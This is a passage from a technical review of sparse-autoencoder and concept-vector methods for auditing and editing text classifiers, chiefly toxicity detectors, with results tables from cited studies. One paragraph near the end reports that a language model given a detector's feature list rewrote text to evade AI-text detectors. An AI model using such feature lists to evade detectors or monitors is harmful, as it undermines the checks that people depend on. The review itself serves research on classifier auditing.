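$$\text{False\_Suff} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (\bar{p}_{\text{hateful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average predicted probability of abuse in each half. A perfect classifier scores 0, and one with the same average for both halves scores 0.5. TweetEval scored 0.50, Civil 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40, so the average scores for hateful and harmless sentences differed by about 0, 0.18 and 0.20. All three classifiers labelled most sentences in both halves as abusive over a wide range of thresholds.

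Under the simplified formula, a classifier that gave every sentence a score of 0.02 would also get 0.5, even though it ignored negative emotion. The measure therefore indicates over-reliance only if the scores themselves are high, as they were here.

### Concept activation vectors

Writing and labelling a challenge set takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried a method that needs only examples of the concept. They inserted several hundred words for disgust and anger into the template "[group] are [word]". They ran these sentences and 1,000 random tweets through each classifier and recorded the vector of the starting token, from which the classifier computes its label. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the vectors of 50 concept sentences from those of 200 tweets. The concept activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector at right angles to the boundary between the two sets.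 It is a direction like those an SAE finds, except that the researcher chooses the concept in advance. Repeating the training on different samples gives a collection of such vectors.

The directional derivative measures how fast the logit for abuse rises when the activations move a tiny distance along $\mathbf{v}$:

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(\mathbf{x} + \epsilon \mathbf{v}) - h(\mathbf{x})}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

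Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the starting token's vector for a text, and $h$ is the part of the classifier that turns this vector into the logit. The attribution formula for SAE features contains the same product of gradient and direction, but multiplies it by the feature's activation to estimate the effect of removing the feature.

Nejadgholi and colleagues computed $S$ for 2,000 ordinary tweets and summarised it with two scores. The direction score is the share of tweets with a positive $S$. The magnitude score is the sum of the positive values divided by the number of tweets. As a control, they computed both scores for concepts made of random tweets.

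In Jigsaw and TweetEval, a small boost along the concept raised the abuse logit on every tweet, compared with 70% of tweets for random concepts. In Civil, it raised the logit on 67% of tweets, which was not significantly different from random concepts. The magnitude score in TweetEval was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. The score was also significantly higher than for random concepts in Civil, but not in Jigsaw.

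They then repeated both tests with groups such as doctors and football players, and with a separate concept and a new 80-sentence challenge set for each of four emotions. In the table, a higher number means more reliance on the cue.

| Cue | False_Suff: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval | Magnitude: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust or anger about protected groups | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
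| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

TweetEval does worst on both measures in every row, and Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can replace a challenge set when comparing classifiers. But with only three classifiers, two unrelated measures would rank the same one worst a third of the time, and these two agree on little else. For all four separate emotions, Jigsaw has a higher magnitude score than Civil but does better on the challenge set. On anger, Civil and TweetEval are almost level on the challenge set, while their magnitude scores differ by a factor of more than eight.

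The concept examples have the form "[group] are [disgusting]". Such sentences are usually abusive, so a vector built from them will partly point towards abuse itself, and even a perfect classifier should respond to it. The examples are also short template sentences, while the comparison texts are tweets, so the vector may encode sentence length or the mention of a protected group along with the emotion. A second set of template sentences with neutral adjectives would have been a better comparison.

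### A small boost and full removal

A classifier can be very sensitive to a small boost of a cue and still not need it. Suppose the gap between the abusive and harmless logits is

$$z = -2 + 3\max(f_{\text{emotion}}, f_{\text{insult}})$$

with each feature between 0 and 1. On a neutral tweet, where both features are off, boosting the emotion feature raises $z$ at the steepest possible rate. On a comment where both are fully active, setting the emotion feature to zero changes nothing, because the insult feature alone keeps $z$ at 1.

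The opposite can happen when a cue matters only in combination with another. Take

$$z = -2 + 4 f_{\text{emotion}} f_{\text{group}}$$

where $f_{\text{group}}$ is active when the text mentions a protected group. On a tweet that mentions no group, boosting emotion has no effect, so a test on ordinary tweets would find no sensitivity at all. On an angry comment about a group, removing the emotion feature lowers the probability of abuse from 0.88 to 0.12.

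Neither a tiny boost nor full removal directly tests sufficiency. A direct test would be to clamp the concept at a realistic high value on harmless text and see whether the classifier flags it, which Nejadgholi and colleagues did not do. They also applied their boost to the final vector, after the layers that relate a word to its context. A classifier whose earlier layers correctly discount "disgusting" in a complaint could therefore still respond strongly to the boost. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against using the scores as absolute measures and warn that a good score does not show that a classifier is free of flaws.

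### SHIFT on an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for cases where the training data gives no evidence that a cue is wrong. To create such a case, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

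They built one classifier on Pythia-70M, a small text-generating model with 70 million parameters, and another on the larger Gemma-2-2B, by training a linear output layer on each model's activations. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's output on the training biographies. Marks and colleagues used a form of attribution that averages the gradient over ten points between a feature's actual value and zero, which makes it more accurate when the effect is not proportional to the change. This gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
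2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the occupation. They rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features, including some that promote female-associated language.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the output layer on the same one-sided training data, with those features still at zero.

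The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50. "Worst" is the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: occupation | Gender | Worst | Gemma: occupation | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
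| Random features zeroed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT, before retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, after retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Best neurons suppressed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data. After retraining, SHIFT matches the oracle's overall accuracy in both models without using any balanced data, but its worst-group accuracy in Pythia remains about three points lower.

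Suppression alone did much less for Gemma than for Pythia. The published figures make it possible to work out why. For male professors and female nurses, gender and occupation point to the same answer. For female professors and male nurses, they point to opposite answers, so the classifier is right about one exactly when it is wrong about the other. If $a$ is the occupation accuracy on the first half of the test set and $b$ the accuracy on the second, then

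$$\text{occupation} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

and adding the two gives $a + \tfrac{1}{2}$. In Pythia, suppression raised $b$ from about 25% to 85% and lowered $a$ from 99% to 93%. In Gemma, $b$ rose from 36% to 75%, but $a$ fell from nearly 100% to 78%. The 43 features evidently carried much of the evidence about occupation as well as gender, and removing them made the classifier worse on the biographies it used to get right. This is the counterpart of benign damage in a harmful-content classifier.

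Retraining repaired that damage, bringing $a$ back to 97% and $b$ to 93%. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the new output layer would have gained from any usable trace of gender left in the activations. Its gender score was only 52.4, which is the strongest evidence that the suppression was thorough.

Zeroing random features is again a weak control, and the neuron baseline is a stronger one. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for the gender signal and set them to their mean activations, using as many neurons as SHIFT had removed features. Pythia improved much less than with SHIFT, and Gemma got slightly worse. They explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for recognising the occupation. They had planned to have people choose the neurons, as people choose the features in SHIFT, but dropped the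 plan because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

Concept bottleneck probing, which uses no SAE, is a stronger competitor to SHIFT. The classifier's only input is how closely each text matches a list of chosen concepts. It reached 83.3% on occupation with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma, the latter higher than SHIFT's accuracy on Gemma before retraining. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the Pythia experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, which raised SHIFT's accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. After retraining, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

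### Is the biography task too easy?

Short biographies indicate gender mostly through words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". A method that found only the features for those words would do well on this test. If the tested method works this way, its success is little evidence of how it would handle cues that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence.

The main evidence comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on SHIFT. The group suppressed gender features at different places in Pythia-70M and measured accuracy on occupation without retraining.

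| Where gender features are suppressed | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Layer 4 only, with a newer type of SAE | 90% |

The embedding is the model's first step and gives each token a fixed vector regardless of the words around it, so suppressing a feature there is much like editing the word itself. This suppression achieved 27 of the 29 points gained by the full set of edits. An operator could probably get a similar result without an SAE or anyone to read its features by deleting pronouns and titles from the biographies before training.

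Suppressing features only in the later layers works nearly as well as also suppressing them in the embedding, and using a single newer SAE at layer 4 works best of all. The Gemma experiment had no SAE for the embedding either, yet suppression lowered the gender score to 51.5. These results show that SHIFT does not depend on the embedding, but they only partly answer the objection, because a feature at layer 4 may still carry the information that the text contained "she".

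Results on harder tasks answer the objection better. Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, in which the type of product is entangled with whether the review is positive. In Gemma, the SAE types ranked similarly to how they did on the biographies, although words like "excellent" probably reveal much of the sentiment. Casademunt (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, suppressed unwanted concepts during training, which removed the gender cue completely. The method succeeded in only 10 of 16 cases on a second task, in which the model saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn which one to answer. The objection therefore seems right about what the biography results can prove, and the method appears less reliable where no short list of words identifies the cue.

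Karvonen and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on the same data can rely on different cues. The Gemma classifier in Marks and colleagues' experiment relied mainly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Gemma classifier on the same pair of occupations, and it relied mainly on occupation, with 86% accuracy on occupation and 64% on gender. They report that the balance depends on training settings such as how many examples the classifier processes at a time. An auditor who knows that a dataset contains a misleading cue therefore can't tell from that alone whether a particular classifier uses it.

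### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes a classifier that overreacts to mentions of minority groups and flags even anti-racist comments. The obvious use of SHIFT in moderation is to apply it to such a classifier. An auditor would zero the features for those mentions and retrain the output layer.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) come closest to testing this in *UNMASK*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and had a language model propose surface patterns that might mislead a classifier. Seven of the ten patterns that passed their statistical checks concern religion, race, sexual orientation or related social issues. The others are frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot". They then had a language model rewrite comments to remove the patterns without changing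 the correct label. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by an average of 43 points for comments with religious keywords and 49 points for those with racial or ethnic identifiers.

These drops overstate the influence of identity words. When a comment contained several of the patterns, the rewriting removed them all, so a comment that mentioned Muslims and called someone an idiot would normally lose both. Derogatory words had the largest effect, at 67 points, but it is debatable whether they are a misleading cue, because the dataset defines toxicity as rude or disrespectful language.

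One remedy they tried, LEACE, calculates a projection that removes the directions associated with given patterns from the model's activations. The table compares it with retraining only the output layer on comments balanced by pattern and label. The figures are accuracy in the worst-performing of 16 groups, each combining one of eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
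|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Directions removed with LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Output layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |

Removing directions helped, but retraining the output layer helped about twice as much. LEACE removed the directions for insults and for "you" as well as those for identity, so the result does not show what suppressing identity alone would do. Removing directions for words that legitimately indicate the label can evidently reduce accuracy a lot. In a separate test on film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to remove directions for words like "excellent" and "terrible", and accuracy fell from 92% to 72%.

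The ordinary BERT classifier performs worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. These errors are missed abuse, and a patch designed only to prevent false alarms could cause more of them. Ravuru and Srivastava saw this trade-off with another remedy, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the suspect patterns. When they used nine of their ten patterns instead of lists from simpler search methods, the BERT classifier's accuracy rose on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but fell on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points.

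Identity words can also cause large language models to miss hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on hateful HateCheck sentences, changing only the group named. The classification changed for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women, such as "I really can't stand women like you", 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. In a model like this, suppressing the feature for women might remove evidence the model already underuses.

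Two further studies test parts of the idea. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) erased a whole concept from a model's representations before classifying toxicity, and found that scores differed less between groups with little loss of accuracy. But equal average scores do not show that the classifier still recognises abuse of each group. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) suppressed demographic SAE features in a language model, though not on toxicity data. It predicted that removing features that merely accompany demographic words would have wider side effects than removing features with a measured effect on the output. That would favour the way SHIFT builds its shortlist.

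None of these studies suppresses individual identity features in a toxicity classifier and then retests it on both hateful and harmless comments about the group, so whether SHIFT carries over to this task is untested. There is reason to expect more trouble than with biographies. Gender is never part of what makes someone a nurse, so an ideal edit can remove it entirely, but the group a sentence targets is often part of what makes it hateful. A classifier that could no longer distinguish "Muslims are disgusting" from "these shoes are disgusting" would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hate speech.

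As with pronouns, an auditor can list most identity words. Suppressing features for single words might therefore be enough, but replacing those words with a placeholder before classification would then achieve the same effect with less work. SHIFT would have an advantage only if the SAE had separate features for mentioning a group and for attacking it, so that an auditor could remove the first and keep the second.

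## Toxicity detectors and audits that rest on a few sparse features

In SHIFT, a person inspects the features behind an existing classifier and deletes the unwanted ones. Other researchers build the detector directly from SAE features. If the detector's output depends only on a short list of features, an auditor can read the whole list and calculate how deleting any one of them would change the output.

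### Qwen-Scope's toxicity rule

The developers of the Qwen language models built such a detector in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which also released SAEs for seven of their models. They used the SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer. For each language, they ran 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts through the model and noted which features were active on at least one token of each text. They then calculated a firing gap for every feature $f$ in every layer:

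$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

The detector uses the $K$ features with the largest gaps in a layer, with $K$ set to 1, 2, 5 or 10. It flags a new text if any of these features is active on any token. It has no weights to train, and nobody has to know what the features mean.

When the rule uses one feature, the first probability is the share of toxic texts it catches, and the second is the share of clean texts it wrongly flags. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore $(1+\Delta_f)/2$, so the firing gap ranks features by their accuracy when used alone. The gap does not measure whether two features fire on the same texts.

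The test set had 1,000 further texts per language, half of them toxic. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the rule flags). In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models, and the middle-to-late layers scored highest. Picking the best layer on the test set inflates this figure, but probably only slightly, because the layer with the largest firing gap in the discovery data was usually the best or close to it.

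Balanced test sets also make F1 higher than it would be in use. Flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67. A rule that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones scores 0.90 on a balanced set. If only 7.9% of comments are toxic, as in the Jigsaw data, the same rule's F1 falls to 0.59, and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

Using more than a very few features brought little benefit. The Qwen team concludes that the toxicity signal is concentrated in a handful of highly selective features. But an extra feature can only add flags under this rule, so it may catch more toxic text and also raise enough false alarms to cancel the gain. The extra features may also fire mostly on texts that the top feature already catches. In that case the signal is redundant, and losing the top feature would reduce detection only slightly. The F1 scores alone are not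 enough to tell which explanation is right.

The team repeated the procedure in 13 languages and also tested the features found in English on the other 12. The English features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and particularly badly in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. The lists of features found separately in each language overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped most in languages where no single layer worked well. An auditor who tests a deletion in English therefore cannot assume it will have the same effect in Amharic.

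The rule counts any activation above zero as firing, and that threshold may be too low. In the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, one feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. If toxicity features behave similarly, a higher threshold could prevent some false alarms without removing a feature altogether.

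### Dropping one feature from the rule

Suppose a detector has three features, A, B and C, and flags any text on which at least one fires. The table shows which features fire on 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments.

| Features that fire | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 2 |
| B only | 5 | 6 |
| C only | 15 | 1 |
| A and B | 30 | 1 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 |
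| All three | 15 | 0 |
| None | 10 | 90 |

Dropping a feature loses only the texts that it alone had flagged. For feature $i$, the share of texts lost is

$$P(f_i \text{ fires and no other selected feature fires})$$

| Rule | Toxic flagged | Harmless flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| A dropped | 80 | 8 | 0.85 |
| B dropped | 85 | 4 | 0.90 |
| C dropped | 75 | 9 | 0.82 |
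| A and B dropped | 45 | 1 | 0.62 |

Feature A fires on 65 toxic comments, B on 55 and C on 45. C also has the smallest firing gap, 0.44, compared with 0.62 for A and 0.48 for B. Removing C does the most damage, because C is the only feature that fires on 15 of the toxic comments. Choosing the feature with the smallest firing gap as the safest to remove would therefore be a mistake here.

Deleting features one at a time also underestimates the effect of removing several together. The detector misses 10 more toxic comments without A and 5 more without B, but it misses 45 more without both, because 30 of those comments activate both A and B but not C.

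Removing B barely changes F1, but the detector then misses five more toxic comments and wrongly flags six fewer harmless ones. At the same rates, 10,000 comments of which 7.9% are toxic would produce about 40 more misses and about 550 fewer false alarms. Many operators would accept that trade-off, but they could not see it from F1 on a balanced test set.

If a detector flags text whenever any one of its features is active, deleting a feature can only remove flags, so it can't cause a new false alarm. If the detector instead adds up weighted features, deleting one with a negative weight can raise the score and cause a false alarm.

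*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes overlap of this kind among a language model's safety features. One feature responds to nearly every category of harm but has only a moderate score for its own contribution, 0.640, which the paper attributes to other features that cover the same categories. Overlap is probably not the whole explanation, because three features with narrower descriptions score even lower, between 0.530 and 0.575.

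### SAE features against ordinary probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. If a probe on SAE features detected toxicity better than a probe on the raw activations, that would be a reason to use SAE features even without an audit.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports such an advantage. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used existing SAEs for three Gemma 2 models. For each text, they summed each feature's activation over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values. Unlike the Qwen rule, this classifier may use thousands of features, each with a positive or negative weight.

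They tested five languages from the same toxicity collection that the Qwen team used. When they trained and tested on English, F1 could exceed 0.99, which suggests that the English texts in this collection are fairly easy to classify. In other languages, a classifier trained on English had an F1 15–20% lower than one trained on the language itself. Translating the texts into English first did not help.

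The advantage over raw activations nearly disappears in the detailed results. Gallifant and colleagues list 12 direct comparisons, covering two models, three layers, and original or translated text. Macro F1, which averages the scores for the toxic and harmless classes, ranges from 0.751 to 0.798 with SAE features and from 0.747 to 0.794 with raw activations. The average difference is less than 0.001. The comparison also favours the SAE features because they come from every token, while the raw-activation probe uses only the last token.

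In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, using 16 or 128 features, with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Both kinds of probe received the last token. For each task, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

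SAE probes did not help with scarce data, unequal classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In some experiments that combined several tokens, SAE probes looked better at first, but improved ordinary probes caught up. The last-token baseline is therefore a likely reason for at least part of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues report, although they suggest that multilingual toxicity may differ from other tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) find the same difficulty across 138 studies, whose differing designs and goals make it hard to judge how effective SAEs are.

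On current evidence, the case for an SAE-based toxicity detector is that people can inspect and edit it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a form of editing on three tasks where their SAE probes performed poorly on unfamiliar text. For each task, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes, had a language model rank them by relevance, and built new probes on the highest-ranked ones. In the task of recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room", the eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments.

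Cutting the probes from eight features to one raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about questions and answers. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper prints an increase of 0.077 but concludes that all eight features are needed, so the change was presumably a decrease. Removing apparently irrelevant features can help, but an auditor has to test each case. The probes were rebuilt after every cut, so the results do not show what deleting features from a fixed detector would do.

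### Zeroing single features in an AI-text detector

Furniturewala and Zubiaga wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet explored applying mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to toxicity classification. It still appears that no published study has zeroed a single SAE feature in a text-only toxicity detector and counted how many verdicts changed. Qwen-Scope comes close by comparing results with one, two, five and ten features, but it changes the number of features in the list and does not remove individual ones.

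The nearest published case concerns AI-written text rather than toxicity. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They took sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and recorded each feature's highest activation in the text. A language model wrote a short description of every feature. To test each description, the model used it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other documents. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the features with accurate descriptions, giving each a weight.

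Because the last step is a weighted sum, attribution gives the exact effect of zeroing a feature. The table shows some of the largest average effects in a detector for academic peer reviews. A positive number means the feature pushes the verdict towards "AI", so zeroing it lowers the "AI" logit.

| What the feature responds to | Effect on the "AI" logit | Human reviews with it | AI reviews with it |
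|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more detail or clarification | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| Double colons after bold section headers | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | +0.52 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion about the paper | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Zeroing even the strongest of these features would rarely change a confident verdict on its own, since lowering the logit by 1 only reduces a probability of 0.99 to 0.97. The double-colon feature almost always indicates AI text when it occurs, but zeroing it changes the logit less than zeroing the clarifying-question feature does.

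Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match what the features do. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's logit with the calculated effect. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection of texts. On that collection, in some versions of the detector, about a third or more of the features moved the logit opposite to the predicted direction. Part of the mismatch comes from the rewriting, which also changed features it was supposed to leave alone.

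Every detector that the researchers trained on the peer reviews scored almost perfectly, which made them suspect shortcuts in the data. The feature list confirmed that the detector relies partly on formatting and punctuation. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit may be legitimate evidence if AI systems show it consistently across contexts, and they let whoever runs the detector decide whether to delete such features.

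The researchers did test a much larger cut, removing every feature whose description scored below 0.7. On unfamiliar text from the varied collection, a detector built on SAEs adapted to that collection had an F1 of 0.922 both before and after the cut. With SAEs without this adaptation, F1 fell from 0.889 to 0.809. An ordinary fine-tuned version of Gemma scored 0.752 on the same texts. They trained a new logistic regression on the remaining features, so these figures show how well other features can compensate after retraining. Deleting the same features from a finished detector could reduce performance more.

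A detailed feature list can also help people evade a detector. A language model given the list of active features produced rewrites that fooled detectors of AI-generated text far more often than general attempts to make the text sound human. Publishing a toxicity detector's features would carry a similar risk.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) removed groups of features from monitors that predict whether an AI agent needs to use a tool in its next step. This task is further from toxicity detection, but the paper does count changed verdicts. In the GPT-OSS monitor, removing the top ten features flipped four of ten decisions and changed the probability by 0.431 on average. Removing 20 also flipped four, but the average change fell to 0.384, so some of the additional features probably pushed the other way. In the Gemma monitor, removing 200 features flipped only one of ten decisions. The paper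 calls the GPT-OSS signal concentrated and the Gemma signal distributed. The flip rates are rough because each model was tested on only ten decisions, but they suggest that not every SAE-based detector relies on a few features.

### Do feature lists help auditors?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) tests whether a list of features helps someone detect that a model was trained on toxic data. One text-generating model was trained on toxic comments from Jigsaw and another on non-toxic ones. In each trial, the auditor saw a comment and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide which model had written the continuation. In some conditions, the auditor also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features out of the 8,192 in a sparse autoencoder.

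The language model Qwen3-14B served as the auditor in this experiment instead of a person, and a language model also wrote the feature descriptions. Human auditors may use the lists differently.

Guo and colleagues measure the information in a list separately from how well an auditor uses it. They measure the information by how much the list would raise the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker that knew exactly how every possible list relates to the two models. This gain is $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, where $R_Z$ is the decision-maker's accuracy with the list and $R_\varnothing$ is its accuracy without any evidence. They measure use by how much the list raises the simulated auditor's accuracy.

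The information increased as the number of features rose from one to three, then levelled off. With three features, an ideal decision-maker could get about 96% of the benefit available from all the evidence. The simulated auditor gained much less, and it continued to gain after the third feature.

| Features shown | Change in the simulated auditor's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
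| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Five features raised accuracy by four percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor fails to extract much of the available information and that training might help. The fourth and fifth features can give an ideal reader almost no new information, so they probably help by repeating the evidence in a form that is easier for the simulated auditor to use. Redundant features may be worth showing to an auditor even if a detector doesn't need them.

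The instructions also differed between conditions, since only the prompt with features assigned Qwen3-14B the role of security analyst. This difference probably mattered little, because a single feature had no effect, but a list of random features under the same instructions would have been a better control.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a classifier. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words as a control raised it by 7. In another experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, none of four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point.

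People used feature lists in the pilot of SAEfarer, a tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for exploring text classifiers. It ranks features by how the classifier labels the texts that activate them. A user can, for example, find which features are associated with science articles that the classifier mislabels as business news. For each feature, the tool shows example texts, a table of correct and incorrect labels, and the average probability of each label at different activation strengths. Users can also type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

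Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They rated the tool 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "good". The pilot did not measure whether they found real faults in the classifier, or whether they would have found them without the tool. Some participants doubted the quality of the SAE because they could not interpret certain features or activate them with their own sentences.

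They wanted to read whole articles rather than just the words around the strongest activation, partly because some of the classifier's apparent errors might have been labeling mistakes in the dataset. Most also wanted to see all the features active on a given text. One asked to see which features often fire together, and another asked which groups of features accompany particular predictions or errors. An auditor planning to delete a feature needs the same information, because a display of one feature at a time cannot show which texts the classifier could still detect through another feature.

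## Boosting features to change emotion and hazard predictions

When a classifier misses abuse, the obvious repair is to boost the features that indicate harm rather than suppress them. Two 2026 studies tried boosting features in language models used as classifiers, though neither tested abuse detection. In one study the models named the emotion in a text, and in the other they looked for medical dangers in patients' messages.

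### Finding emotion features by zeroing them

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, studied six models from Google's Gemma family and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted each model to choose which of six emotions a text expresses, with a separate logit for each emotion. To find which SAE features were behind the answers, they zeroed features and measured how much each emotion's logit fell. In the figures below, the first two columns are averages over 11 combinations of model and SAE, and the last is an average over the seven models.

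| Emotion | Causal features found | Logit lost, one feature zeroed | Logit lost, one layer's features zeroed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fear and surprise depend on a few strong features, while disgust depends on about twice as many weak ones. This may be partly because disgust covers different things. In Gemma-2-2B, some disgust features respond to contamination, such as accidentally eating a spoiled pistachio, and others to bad behaviour, such as a fellow soldier's cruelty. Some features count towards more than one emotion, so the average feature counts for the six emotions add up to 291, while the average number of distinct features is 251.

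The flip rate depends on the layer and the emotion. Zeroing an emotion's features changes the model's answer more often in later layers than in earlier ones. The paper plots the flip rates for each model and emotion but does not tabulate them. The logits show the same trend. When Shu and colleagues compared neighbouring layers that contain causal features, zeroing the later layer's features affected the logit more in all 42 combinations of model and emotion. Features in later layers can also restore much of what an earlier edit removes.

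### The same boost for disgust and surprise

Without any edit, the models were worst at disgust and surprise, with average F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.32. Shu and colleagues therefore picked causal features for each of these emotions by hand and multiplied their activations by the same factor, from 1.2 up to 16. Boosting disgust features raised the F1 for disgust to roughly 0.6, levelling off at a factor of about 8, and left most other emotions unaffected. Boosting surprise features made the models worse at nearly every emotion.

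The paper links the harm to the overlap between surprise features and features for other emotions, especially joy, which are often active together. Multiplying a surprise feature on a joyful text could push "surprise" above "joy". But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because disgust features are often active together with anger features, and boosting the disgust features did little damage.

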